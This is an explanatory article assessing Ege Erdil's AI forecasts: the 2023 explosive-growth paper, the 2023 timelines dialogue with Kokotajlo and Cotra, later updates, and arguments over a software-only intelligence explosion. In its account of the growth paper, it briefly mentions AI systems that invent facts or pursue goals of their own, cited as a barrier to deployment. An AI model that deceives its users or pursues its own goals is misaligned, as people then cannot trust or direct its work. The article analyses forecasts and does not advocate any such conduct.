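# Ege Erdil's AI forecasting record, from Metaculus to Epoch AI and Mechanize

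## Forecasting on Metaculus and the first work on AI and economic growth, to September 2023

Ege Erdil is a researcher and forecaster who studies how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to progress and how it will affect the economy. Erdil thinks AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does today, but also that AI able to do all the work people do on a computer is further off than most AI forecasters think. People seldom hold both views. Erdil's own forecast dates for such AI have become considerably earlier over the years.

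Tamay Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that he came across Erdil on a chat server for Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events. Erdil was then studying computer science in Ankara, and Besiroglu was a graduate student at Cambridge. Besiroglu went on to co-found Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and hired Erdil there. The two were publishing together by December 2022. Erdil was still on Epoch's research team in March 2025, when Erdil and Barnett (2025), in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, debated how soon AI would transform the world. He co-founded the company Mechanize in April 2025 and was at Google DeepMind by November 2026.

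### How a forecast is scored

Probability forecasts are usually judged by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gave 10% to an event that then happens scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, while someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, the first forecaster scores 0.01 and the second again scores 0.25. Over many events that each happen about one time in ten, the first forecaster will average about 0.09, so a single bad miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Scores become informative over many questions, and even then mostly in comparison with other people's scores on the same questions, because some questions are much easier than others.

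Long-range AI forecasts fit this scheme badly. Forecasters usually give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median of 2060 is a 50% forecast that the event will happen by 2060, so it will score 0.25 whatever happens. The forecaster's other predictions can still turn out right or wrong. If the same person also gave a 10% chance of the event by 2030, that forecast can be checked by 2030. Nearer-term claims can be checked too, such as those about the revenue of AI companies or which tasks machines will manage first.

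Erdil's predictions fall into three grades. A prediction is resolved when its date has passed or its event has happened, so anyone can check it. It is running ahead or behind when its date is still to come but progress has clearly been faster or slower than the forecast implied. All other predictions are not yet due, even if they look implausible today.

### The Metaculus record

Erdil's profile on the discussion forum LessWrong links to a Metaculus account, but no public score, rank or tournament placing for that account can be found. His accuracy on Metaculus, including on its AI questions, is therefore unknown and can't count for or against him.

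Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest* names Erdil among the winners, out of more than 20 entries, for an essay that used a hyperbolic growth model to investigate how quickly the world economy might grow. (In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger.) Metaculus' *AI Progress Essay Contest* asked for pieces that drew together the site's AI forecasts and worked out their implications, so judges were rewarding analysis rather than the accuracy of forecasts. The essay shows that Erdil was already thinking about the subject of the 2023 paper.

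Forecasters can build real track records on Metaculus. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, the site's paid "Pro Forecasters" must have scored in the top 2% of its users on at least 75 resolved questions and have at least a year of forecasting experience. Rank on the site's overall leaderboard, however, partly reflected persistence. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, the forecaster Eli Lifland attributed a ninth place there to having tried to predict on nearly every question for about a year.

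The remaining evidence is reputation, and it comes mainly from Besiroglu, Erdil's friend, co-author and business partner. Besiroglu told Patel that Erdil, while still an undergraduate, knew more about economics and the history of economic growth than almost any of Besiroglu's peers at Cambridge. Someone can know a great deal of economic history and still forecast poorly, but Erdil's public writing gives the claim about knowledge some support. In the summer of 2023 alone, Erdil posted a long piece on whether Chinese productivity was lower than in 1956 and a short one on how the speed of computer memory favours running AI models at large scale. The best evidence of how Erdil was thinking in these years is the paper published that September.

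### The 2023 paper on explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether AI that can stand in for human workers would speed up economic growth about tenfold, to 30% a year or more. They counted growth as explosive only if world output in some year exceeded 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which rules out a crash followed by a rebound. A 2021 report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also supported their paper, had used the same 30% threshold.

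Both works start from a historical puzzle. Over the last 10,000 years growth sped up enormously, but then for about 150 years income per person in the richest economies grew at a steady pace. The Open Philanthropy report explains this with a feedback loop that broke. For most of history more output meant more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output. In the late 19th century people who grew richer began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more workers. AI might restore the loop, because factories can make more chips much as they make other goods.

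The argument can be illustrated with a production function in which output is A × K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and A is technology, the know-how that gets more from the same inputs. These exponents are illustrative; the paper uses 0.7 for labour where it needs a number. If capital doubles and the workforce stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 32%. Income has then grown less than capital, so the next doubling is harder to fund, and growth through investment alone slows. If AI can do the work, money can buy L as well as K. Doubling both doubles output, which pays for doubling both again.

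That alone gives steady growth. Growth accelerates because a bigger economy can also put more into research, which raises A. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. To account for this, the paper uses an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which is about 0.32 for the United States. In the long run, each doubling of research effort multiplies technology by 2^0.32, an increase of roughly 25%. If the machines, workers and research in the example all double, output ends up around 2.5 times as large.

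Erdil and Besiroglu turn this into a general condition. Growth keeps speeding up if r + d is greater than 1, where r is the returns to research and d is the returns to scale on all the inputs that investment can increase. If the sum equals 1, growth is steady. In the example, an economy that can accumulate only capital has r = 0.32 and d = 0.4, which add up to 0.72. Once AI workers count as an input that investment can increase, d rises to 1 and the sum to 1.32. Growth would still speed up with a lower d, as long as it stayed above 0.68. Taken literally, the equations send output to infinity in finite time, which no economy will do, so the useful question is how far growth gets before something stops it.

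The second driver needs no new technology. With A held fixed, an economy could grow just by buying AI workers, at a rate that depends on what each one costs. The paper takes a mid-range estimate of the human brain's computation, 10^15 operations a second, and prices it on 2023 chips at about $15,000 per worker. At that price, growth reaches 30% a year if the economy saves a fifth of its output, which Western countries have often done.

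This calculation is fragile, and the paper is fairly open about that. If the brain does ten times as much computation as assumed, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the same saving rate yields growth of only about 6%. The 20% saving rate also ignores depreciation. If chips and machines lose around 30% of their value a year, the necessary rate doubles to 40%, which has precedents in East Asia but few elsewhere. The paper prices chips over a three-year life, so the 40% rate seems to follow from its own assumptions. On the other hand, it holds chip prices constant, even though the cost of a given amount of computation had been halving roughly every two and a half years.

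A subtler objection to the second driver is that output grew in the past partly because there were more people to consume it. If AIs do not count as consumers, all the extra output has to go to the existing human population, and each person would have to consume vastly more of much the same goods. Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection has some force, especially if AI fails to speed up research. They reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude without any new inventions.

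The third driver is a one-off jump in output. If AI makes most tasks nearly free but a fraction f of them still needs people, workers crowd into those remaining tasks and total output rises. The size of the rise depends on f and on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well plentiful goods can make up for scarce ones. With a tenth of tasks left to people and an elasticity of 0.5, output rises 100-fold. That averages 30% a year if spread over 17 years, but not over 50, and the authors rate this as the weakest of their three arguments. They also note that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could have run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, fewer than the American labour force, so a jump of this kind would require many more chips.

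### The objections and their odds

The paper then rates how likely each of nine objections is to block explosive growth, using a verbal scale on which "unlikely" means 10–33% and "very unlikely" means 1–10%.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely |
| Automation proceeds slowly, task by task | Unlikely |
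| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to deploy widely | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
| Research proves harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| People insist on human-made goods and services | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies never had such an effect | Very unlikely |
| Physical limits bind | Very unlikely |

Regulation gets the longest discussion in the paper. Training a frontier model takes huge, visible data centres, so governments could restrict it. They could also bar AI from courtrooms and hospitals or deny developers the data they need. The counterargument is that governments would have a strong incentive to allow a technology that could multiply their country's output and military power. In this respect AI resembles nuclear weapons more than nuclear energy, and arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. Britain banned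 the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s, but smugglers got around the bans, and Parliament had abandoned them by the 1840s. As training got cheaper, any ban on AI would also become harder to police each year. Erdil was still making a version of this argument in 2025, when he told Patel that people judge the odds of regulation from housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, none of which would have doubled the economy. But he expected regulation to be the main obstacle, and to lead to fast growth in some jurisdictions and slow growth in others.

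Erdil and Besiroglu start with a rough historical estimate of the chance that a scarce input will hold back growth. Growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since farming began, and one serious bottleneck has appeared in that time, the slowdown in population. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth accelerates a further tenfold. Their own estimate is well below that because the most obvious candidates, energy and land, are far from their limits. Sunlight reaching the Earth exceeds human energy use about a thousandfold, and cities cover only one or two per cent of habitable land. Whether power stations and factories could be built quickly enough is a harder question. Their main reason for optimism is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached 15% at its peak. The world would need to manage double that. They treat this as "not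 sufficiently far out of distribution" to be a major concern, though planning delays for projects such as transmission lines may be a reason for more caution.

The objection that automation could be slow matters most for Erdil's later work. Some tasks may need vastly more computation and data than others, and general-purpose robotics is the most likely to lag. If so, even a 10,000-fold rise in output could take 80 years, with growth averaging about 12% a year. Erdil and his co-author call this among the more compelling reasons for doubt. They answer that nobody had seriously proposed that full automation would take more than ten billion times the training computation at which AI first noticeably affects the economy, and they expected the world to cover that gap in 30 to 40 years at the slowest. They also argue that the last tasks to be automated are the ones limiting output, so growth would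 be concentrated near the end.

The authors treat alignment, getting AI systems to do reliably what their users intend, as a practical obstacle. Companies will not hand over decisions to systems that invent facts or pursue goals of their own. If that leaves a quarter of all tasks with people, and abundant goods substitute poorly for scarce ones (an elasticity of one third), the one-off jump shrinks from 100-fold to eightfold. Spread over a couple of decades, an eightfold increase would not be explosive growth. The authors think both assumptions are pessimistic, but alignment problems are their best reason for taking the one-quarter figure seriously.

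If the nine objections were independent, the stated ranges would imply a 9% to 57% chance of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu call it "about as likely as not", which means 33–66% on their scale. They argue that the objections are correlated, because if a large supply of intelligence can get round one bottleneck, it can probably get round the next. That seems reasonable, but their estimate depends heavily on it. They add that anyone who puts the chance below 20%, given AI that can do most or all tasks, is being unreasonably sceptical.

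The paper gives two different forecasts of explosive growth, which affects scoring. Its discussion section gives even odds of explosive growth this century if near-complete automation arrives. Its introduction gives about even odds that automation and explosive growth will both happen, a noticeably bolder claim that the paper acknowledges in a footnote it does not argue for. The analysis supports only the conditional forecast.

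### What economists make of it, and what growth figures can show

The economists' most serious objection predates the paper. In 2018, Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed that an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow at an ordinary pace, because whatever remains essential and hard to improve comes to dominate costs. Erdil and Besiroglu do not dispute this mechanism, known as the Baumol effect, but they say that its defenders rarely quantify it, and that with plausible numbers output would still rise a great deal before the bottleneck held it back.

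The weak point here is the source of the paper's elasticities. They range from 0.45 to 0.87 and measure how easily American firms have swapped capital for labour, in an economy where neither became a thousand times more abundant than the other. Nobody knows whether they would hold if one did, and the results are very sensitive to them. With a tenth of tasks left to people, lowering the elasticity from a half to a third cuts the gain from 100-fold to about 32-fold. The paper acknowledges that it applies growth models far outside the range where anyone has tested them. Economists had not settled the matter three years later. Karger (2026) opens a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by asking whether automation will raise productivity enough to change the economy's long-run path.

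Forecasters have been similarly divided. Matthew Barnett asked Metaculus users almost exactly the paper's question in *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, which concerns growth of 30% in any of the 15 years after such AI appears. By October 2024 the community put the probability at 57%. But another Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI*, which asks about the average growth of the world economy, had a median forecast of roughly 9% a year at that time. It defines AGI as AI about as capable as people in all areas. Both forecasts can be right if the surge comes late or lasts only a year or two, and the second is based on forecasts from just 25 people.

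World output has grown at low single-digit rates since 2023, about a tenth of the threshold, and forecasters expect similar growth in the near term. In June 2026 the central estimate on Metaculus' *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* was 4.39%. This should not be counted against Erdil, because the paper's claim applies only once AI can replace most human labour, including physical work, at a tolerable cost, and that has not happened. Slow growth during partial automation would also be weak evidence against the claim, because the gains it predicts are concentrated near the end of the process.

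The same feature makes the claim hard to disprove early, which is a weakness in a forecast. The claim would look wrong if growth stayed at 3% for a decade or two while machines could do nearly every job for less than a human wage. It can't be judged before then. The more pressing question was when such machines would arrive, and Erdil gave dates two months after the paper appeared.

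## The November 2023 exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, and how its forecasts have fared

The forecasts came from a three-hour written conversation that Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, published as *AI Timelines*. Erdil discussed timelines with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who had written an influential report on when to expect transformative AI. The main question was when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs people then held, whether or not it actually replaced them. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Erdil later recalled in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* that each forecast was about a factor of three from the next.

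Erdil's 40 years was the median of a wide distribution. He gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. He said the median reflected the odds at which he would bet on intuition. A second question was when humanity would use a thousand times as much energy as in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 2031 and Erdil's was 2177.

### Why Erdil's date was so much later

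Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from models that treat computing power, or compute, as the main thing to forecast. The forecaster estimates how much compute it would take to train AI that can do human work, then estimates when a developer will have that much. Better algorithms are treated as reducing the amount needed. Tom Davidson had extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up its own development.

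Erdil gave even odds that in 30 years he would conclude that Davidson's model had captured all or most of what mattered. If so, he would roughly agree with Cotra's dates. If not, he saw no other clear route from the AI of 2023 to AI that could do everything, and he defaulted to the long timescales he thought suited a technology that people believe is possible but have no concrete plan for building.

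A hypothetical example shows how giving 50% weight to models with a 13-year median can produce a 40-year median overall. Suppose the chance by 2063 is 80% if the compute-based models are right and 20% if they are wrong. With equal weights, the combined chance is 50%, so the median is 2063. The result depends heavily on the weights. If Erdil had given the models 70% weight, the combined chance by 2063 would have been 62% and the median would have come sooner. His late date therefore mostly reflected how likely he thought the models were to be missing something.

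Cotra thought the people who had bet on compute deserved more credit. She argued that "compute" covers everything from simulating evolution to building agents out of language models, and that those people, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, had come closest to predicting when AI would start to get interesting. Erdil replied that, as he understood it second-hand, Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain around 2010. If that happened in 2037 instead, Moravec's estimate of the wait would have been off by about a factor of two. Erdil also agreed that more compute makes AI more capable, but he expected that to be true even in worlds where compute alone is never enough. This seems the better of his two replies. Both views predicted steady progress up to 2023, so that progress was little evidence for one over the other.

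He also distrusted arguments with extreme conclusions, especially about energy use. One can tell a compelling story for or against a thousandfold increase within 20 years, and he found it hard to judge how much either should move him. As an example of his own fallibility, he cited an argument in Cotra's report, which used evolution's total computation as a ceiling on what AI might need. Erdil had thought this solid until he noticed that it ignored a selection effect, because only a planet where evolution succeeded has anyone on it to make the estimate. The correction turned out not to matter, but he had missed it at first, and he expected there to be others.

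Cotra told Kokotajlo that his timeline left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil thought the same about Cotra's timeline. Kokotajlo replied that the law describes the planning fallacy, which affects forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, and doesn't apply to extrapolating trends. Nobody, he said, halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for delays. He said he had already corrected for the fallacy in his own forecast by imagining a route to AGI in 2025 and doubling the wait to get 2027. The distinction is a good one, but it leaves open whether the trends being extrapolated measure the ability to do a job, which was much of what Erdil doubted.

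His most concrete doubt was about transfer learning, the ability to use what was learned on one kind of task to quickly master a very different one. Cotra's example was the human brain, which evolved for hunting antelope on the savannah but can also run a company. Erdil saw nothing comparable in language models. He expected the systems of 2033 to be very good at some things and bizarrely bad at others, and pointed to reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could not play noughts and crosses. He thought such gaps would matter when companies tried to use AI in ordinary jobs.

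Cotra agreed about the weakness but thought a system could speed up AI development without being able to learn everything. Evolution gave grizzly bears an instinct for catching salmon, she said, so they don't have to reason it out. Developers could likewise train AI directly on coding and AI research until it was very good at both. She gave a 15% chance to a world as slow as Erdil's median one or slower, and 25% to one as fast as Kokotajlo's or faster.

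### Scoring Erdil's "median world"

Erdil then sketched a median world, a version of the next decade that he thought neither especially fast nor especially slow. He hedged much of it with "maybe" and warned that it was not very representative of the outcomes he considered plausible. Even so, it was easier to check than anything he had previously written about AI.

Erdil forecast in November 2023 that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, in late 2028. This was too slow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, 20 months after the forecast, each with five of the six problems solved. In July 2026, AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores.

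Erdil expected single AI labs to earn around $30 billion a year in ten years, or by late 2033, but revenue was growing well ahead of that pace by early 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the dialogue on LessWrong at the time, noted that OpenAI had taken in $4 billion in 2024 and that AI companies' revenue was tripling each year. On that trend, OpenAI would reach about $30 billion in 2026. Erdil had a good reason to expect slower growth, since few companies triple their sales for several years running, but he later singled out revenue as the miss that had most changed his mind.

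Erdil forecast training runs of 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) in five to ten years, which is not due before late 2028. Progress here is not obviously ahead of what he expected. Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with under 10^26 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the bottom of his range. That makes the Olympiad result more awkward for him, because he had expected impressive mathematics to arrive alongside enormous training runs, and it came without them. He had also doubted that even 10^30 FLOP would produce AI able to take over most tasks in the economy.

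Erdil forecast that AI in 2030 would be unable to do all of an engineer's work or run a lab. He thought it might lose the thread over long chains of reasoning, fail to debug complicated code that ran badly, or have poor intuitions about which research to pursue. The best evidence on the first two comes from METR, an organisation that rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert and measures the length of task that AI can complete about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February 2026, up from about five hours for the model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, had predicted in January that the figure would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March she guessed it would pass 100 hours.

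Those numbers are rough because METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to measure the model. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Still, of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. It solved only four reliably, which is not good enough to replace an engineer. Cotra also pointed out that AI agents had completed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. She suspected that most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, though dividing them up well takes someone who understands the whole project.

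So AI has progressed faster than the claim about engineers predicted, at least for self-contained software work, and stronger models have come out since. The claim about running a lab has not yet reached its date and could easily turn out to be right. Running a lab takes research judgement, hiring, negotiation and dealing with suppliers, and success at eight-hour programming tasks is weak evidence about most of that.

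Erdil also predicted that the term AGI would become less useful, because AI would meet some definitions of it long before others. He imagined systems that could pass as human in casual conversation but couldn't step into an ordinary job. This prediction has held up better than the dates he forecast. Cotra wrote in early 2025 that she had expected an assistant good enough to book her flights and restaurants before AI could do programming tasks of an hour or more, but that the programming came first.

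### The unfamiliar video game

The others also asked Erdil what would change his mind. They proposed a hypothetical in which a developer trains an AI to pick up new video games, using only platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels, and then shows it a first-person shooter. Erdil said he would probably change his timeline substantially if the AI became decent at the shooter after about an hour of play, as the AI experienced it. In his summary of the discussion, Habryka wrote that Erdil would move to something like Cotra's timeline.

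The nearest thing to this test is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. At launch, people could solve all the games, and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize figures of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. He reported a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup.

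This meets much of the test. The models learn unfamiliar rules during play, from little experience, which is close to what Erdil thought was missing. It is harder to judge how far the games are from what the models were trained on. ARC-AGI-3's games differ in their rules but share a simple visual format, and none requires the fast reactions and three-dimensional navigation of a shooter. Cotra raised this problem in the dialogue, when Kokotajlo imagined a model that could play some games decently at the first attempt. She said that someone with Erdil's views should care a lot about how its developer had trained it, and asked how far the transfer would be if savannah to boardroom counted as 100. If developers trained their models on thousands of similar puzzles, the distance is short. On Erdil's own terms, the results seem to warrant some update, but they fall short of the demonstration he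 agreed to.

### Odds along a six-step scenario

Near the end of the exchange, Kokotajlo wrote a quick scenario in which AGI arrives in 2026. Each participant then gave the probability they would put on "AGI by 2027" at each step if the scenario had come true up to that point.

| Step in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4 that can also use a screen, mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
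| 2. Late 2024: a version that works as a general assistant, and is a hit | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model that plays some games decently at first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Late 2025: millions treat the AI as a co-worker, and AI researchers get about twice as much done | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: AI does nearly all the machine-learning research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |
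| 6. Late 2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Step 5 raised Erdil's estimate from 30% to 95%, multiplying his odds by about 44, while it roughly doubled Cotra's and Kokotajlo's odds. Erdil explained that he had read the step as AI doing basically all the work of running a lab, which he couldn't picture without AGI. If the AI automated only the research, he would be well below 95% and might not update at all. He didn't expect such a system to exist, because he thought AI that could take over the research could take over the rest too. Cotra did expect AI that could do the research but not the rest.

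The scenario was a thought experiment, not Kokotajlo's median forecast, which had AGI arriving in 2027. Erdil complained at the time that its steps were too vague for anyone to tell later whether they had happened, and he turned out to be right when the two revisited it in 2026. Kokotajlo thought the world was roughly at step 4, although models still did not learn continually from their work in the way the step described. Erdil thought it was at step 4 in some respects and step 3 in others. He found that the scenario looked pretty good if every wait were 1.7 times as long, which would put step 4 at the end of 2026. The steps had taken longer than imagined, as Hofstadter's law would suggest, while METR's measurements had moved faster than Cotra's extrapolation of their trend.

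In the same exchange, Erdil said his predictions about the rate of progress had been "consistently too bearish" because he had allowed for the chance that scaling would hit a bottleneck. He said actual progress was at about the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in late 2023, with higher percentiles meaning faster progress. He no longer remembered what he had meant by step 4, but did not accept that he should now be at 30%.

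By that reckoning the error was not extraordinary, since one outcome in four or five should land that far out. The Olympiad and revenue forecasts also missed for related reasons, so they shouldn't count as two independent failures. But Erdil is grading his own forecasts, and percentiles that nobody wrote down beforehand are easy to adjust. His 6% probability of AGI by the end of 2027 is harder to adjust, and it can be scored once someone decides what counts as AGI. If AGI arrives by then, Erdil will get a Brier score of 0.88, against 0.64 for Cotra's 20% and 0.25 for Kokotajlo's 50%. If it does not, Erdil will score 0.004, Cotra 0.04 and Kokotajlo 0.25 again.

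### The bet over dinner

Sometime between the dialogue and the end of 2024, Erdil and Kokotajlo had dinner and identified a more personal test of their disagreement. Kokotajlo had many ideas for machine-learning experiments but did not code, so they considered when he could get most of them built and run with AI assistants in place of human engineers. He would design the experiments and interpret the results, and the AI would write and debug the code. Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and Erdil thought it probably would not happen within 15. Kokotajlo posted a summary of their positions, and Erdil confirmed it.

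They bet no money, but agreed that if it happened within four years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and if it didn't, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's. The four years run out in 2027 or 2028, depending on the date of the dinner, and only Kokotajlo can say whether AI can handle most of his ideas. But the evidence strongly favours his view, and fifteen years looks much too long. Small experiments of this kind are often the sort of work METR measures in hours. Erdil said in the 2026 exchange that by the end of 2025 he had become comfortable letting AI write code without checking all of it by hand.

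Erdil appears to have made no other public bet on AI. His colleagues Barnett and Besiroglu made a better-known one in 2022. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven AI milestones would happen by 2026, or by 2030 at longer odds. Both had conceded by December 2023.

### What the participants thought in 2025

Reviews of the dialogue appeared on LessWrong in early 2025. Kokotajlo's forecast had barely changed, and his median for AGI was still 2027. AI had done better on tests of longer, independent work than he had expected, but big new models had come out more slowly than he had expected.

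Cotra's timelines had become substantially shorter. In late 2023 she had begun funding tests of AI on tasks that take experts 15 minutes to a few hours, and had expected AI to master them in two to three years. It seemed likely to take half that time. Her view was now close to that of Greenblatt, who placed himself about halfway between her old view and Kokotajlo's. Her disappointment with AI assistants for people who don't program was a slight reason for longer timelines.

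Erdil wrote that things had moved faster than he expected, but only in some respects. His median estimate for the complete automation of remote jobs was now 30 years away instead of 40, which Kokotajlo read as 2055. (The original question asked about 99% of jobs, so the new wording is a little more demanding.) Revenue struck Erdil most. Mathematics and revenue had both outrun his expectations by a factor of about two or three, but he declined to shorten his timeline by that much because he thought progress was still roughly on trend in keeping track of long tasks, acting independently and managing a plan.

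The distinction was reasonable, since a remote job needs those abilities and an Olympiad paper doesn't. Kokotajlo answered that the trend itself was fast. By METR's measure, AI could already complete 40-minute tasks half the time, and that task length was doubling about every 200 days, so within about four years AI should be doing a day's research or coding on its own. He added that succeeding half the time is a lower standard than doing the work as well as a person. By April, Erdil's estimate had fallen from 30 years to a median of about 20 (Erdil 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*).

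## The argument against a software-only intelligence explosion

Erdil's 20-year median in April 2025 depended partly on his rejection of a software-only intelligence explosion, which could make AI arrive much sooner. In this scenario, which Erdil calls a software-only singularity, AI improves AI software and the improved AI does the next round of research faster, while the stock of computer chips barely grows. In November 2026 Erdil told Patel that this idea was his main disagreement with Kokotajlo (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel 2026).

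### The feedback loop

Suppose AI can do all the work of AI researchers, and a developer runs as many of these artificial researchers as its chips allow. The researchers find an algorithm that doubles software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work each chip can do. The same chips can now run twice as many researchers, who look for the next improvement. But they find the easier improvements first, so each doubling takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the amount of research each doubling takes.

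The usual measure of this is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. The condition for acceleration was easier to meet in the 2023 growth model because investment could also buy more machines. In the simplest version of the software loop, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 19% more if r is 0.8. With r at 0.8, automating research would still give a large boost at first, but the boost would fade.

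Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho, a colleague at Epoch AI, tried to measure r in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For the chess program Stockfish, where the data are unusually good, their central estimate was about 0.8, with a margin of error that extends past the threshold of 1. Their central estimates for other software, including computer vision, were mostly above 1, but the data were thinner and the margins wider. Chess programs may also be a poor guide to frontier AI. Researchers in these fields had faster computers every year, and attributing gains from hardware to the researchers' work would make an estimate of r too high.

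Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, puts more weight on the higher estimates. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that r could well exceed 1 for AI, partly because better software makes artificial researchers more capable as well as more numerous. But Forethought's estimate of the explosion's size is fairly restrained. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden gave about a 60% chance that, once AI has automated AI research, more than three years of progress would happen in under a year, and only about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

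### Erdil's three objections

Erdil's first objection, in April 2025, was that a researcher's job is probably about as hard to automate as remote work in general, because writing code and reasoning about results are only part of it and the rest is messy in the way most jobs are. If he is right, AI will not take over research years before it takes over other office work, and the loop of AI improving AI software will start too late to bring forward the automation of remote work.

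The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a similar point about a chart of internal automation that Anthropic published in September 2026. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people the essential work between those tasks. He cites the precedent of software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster. However, Cotra's 2023 point that developers can train AI directly on AI research still applies.

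Erdil's second objection is that research needs compute and data as well as thought. Researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments on chips. A standard production function shows how much the need for compute could matter. Let research output be (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where L is research labour, C is compute for experiments, and both start at 1. The exponent ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = −1 they are strong complements, and as ρ approaches 0 the function approaches √(L × C), the Cobb-Douglas case. The table holds compute fixed and raises labour. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured ρ well.

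| Exponent ρ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (strong complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

If research labour and compute are strong complements, a thousandfold rise in labour only about doubles research output, and the explosion ends almost at once. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the same rise multiplies output by about 32. But even in that case, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips raises output by only about 41%, so if r measures the return to labour and compute together, it has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

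In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closer to the truth. They collected figures on staff and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and estimated how easily the companies could replace one with the other. In their baseline model, labour and compute were good substitutes. The two became strong complements when Whitfill and Wu assumed that useful experiments must grow with the size of the best models, so that a given amount of compute is enough for fewer experiments each year. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones, and data from four companies aren't enough to settle that.

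Erdil's third, closely related objection is that most important software advances appear to work only at large scale and to need large amounts of compute to discover. If so, "software efficiency" is not a single multiplier that applies to models of every size, and past software progress may have depended on growing training runs. Erdil had worked on several attempts to measure that progress but still called the field's understanding of it "quite poor".

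Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such algorithms count against an explosion but judges the effect small. He gives a made-up example in which a new design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Someone who measures software progress over many years, while training runs grow, will credit the software with gains that came partly from scale. Over a few months scale changes little, so the error is small, and Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress over periods that short. His guess is reasonable, but the companies keep this information private, and he asks them to publish the data.

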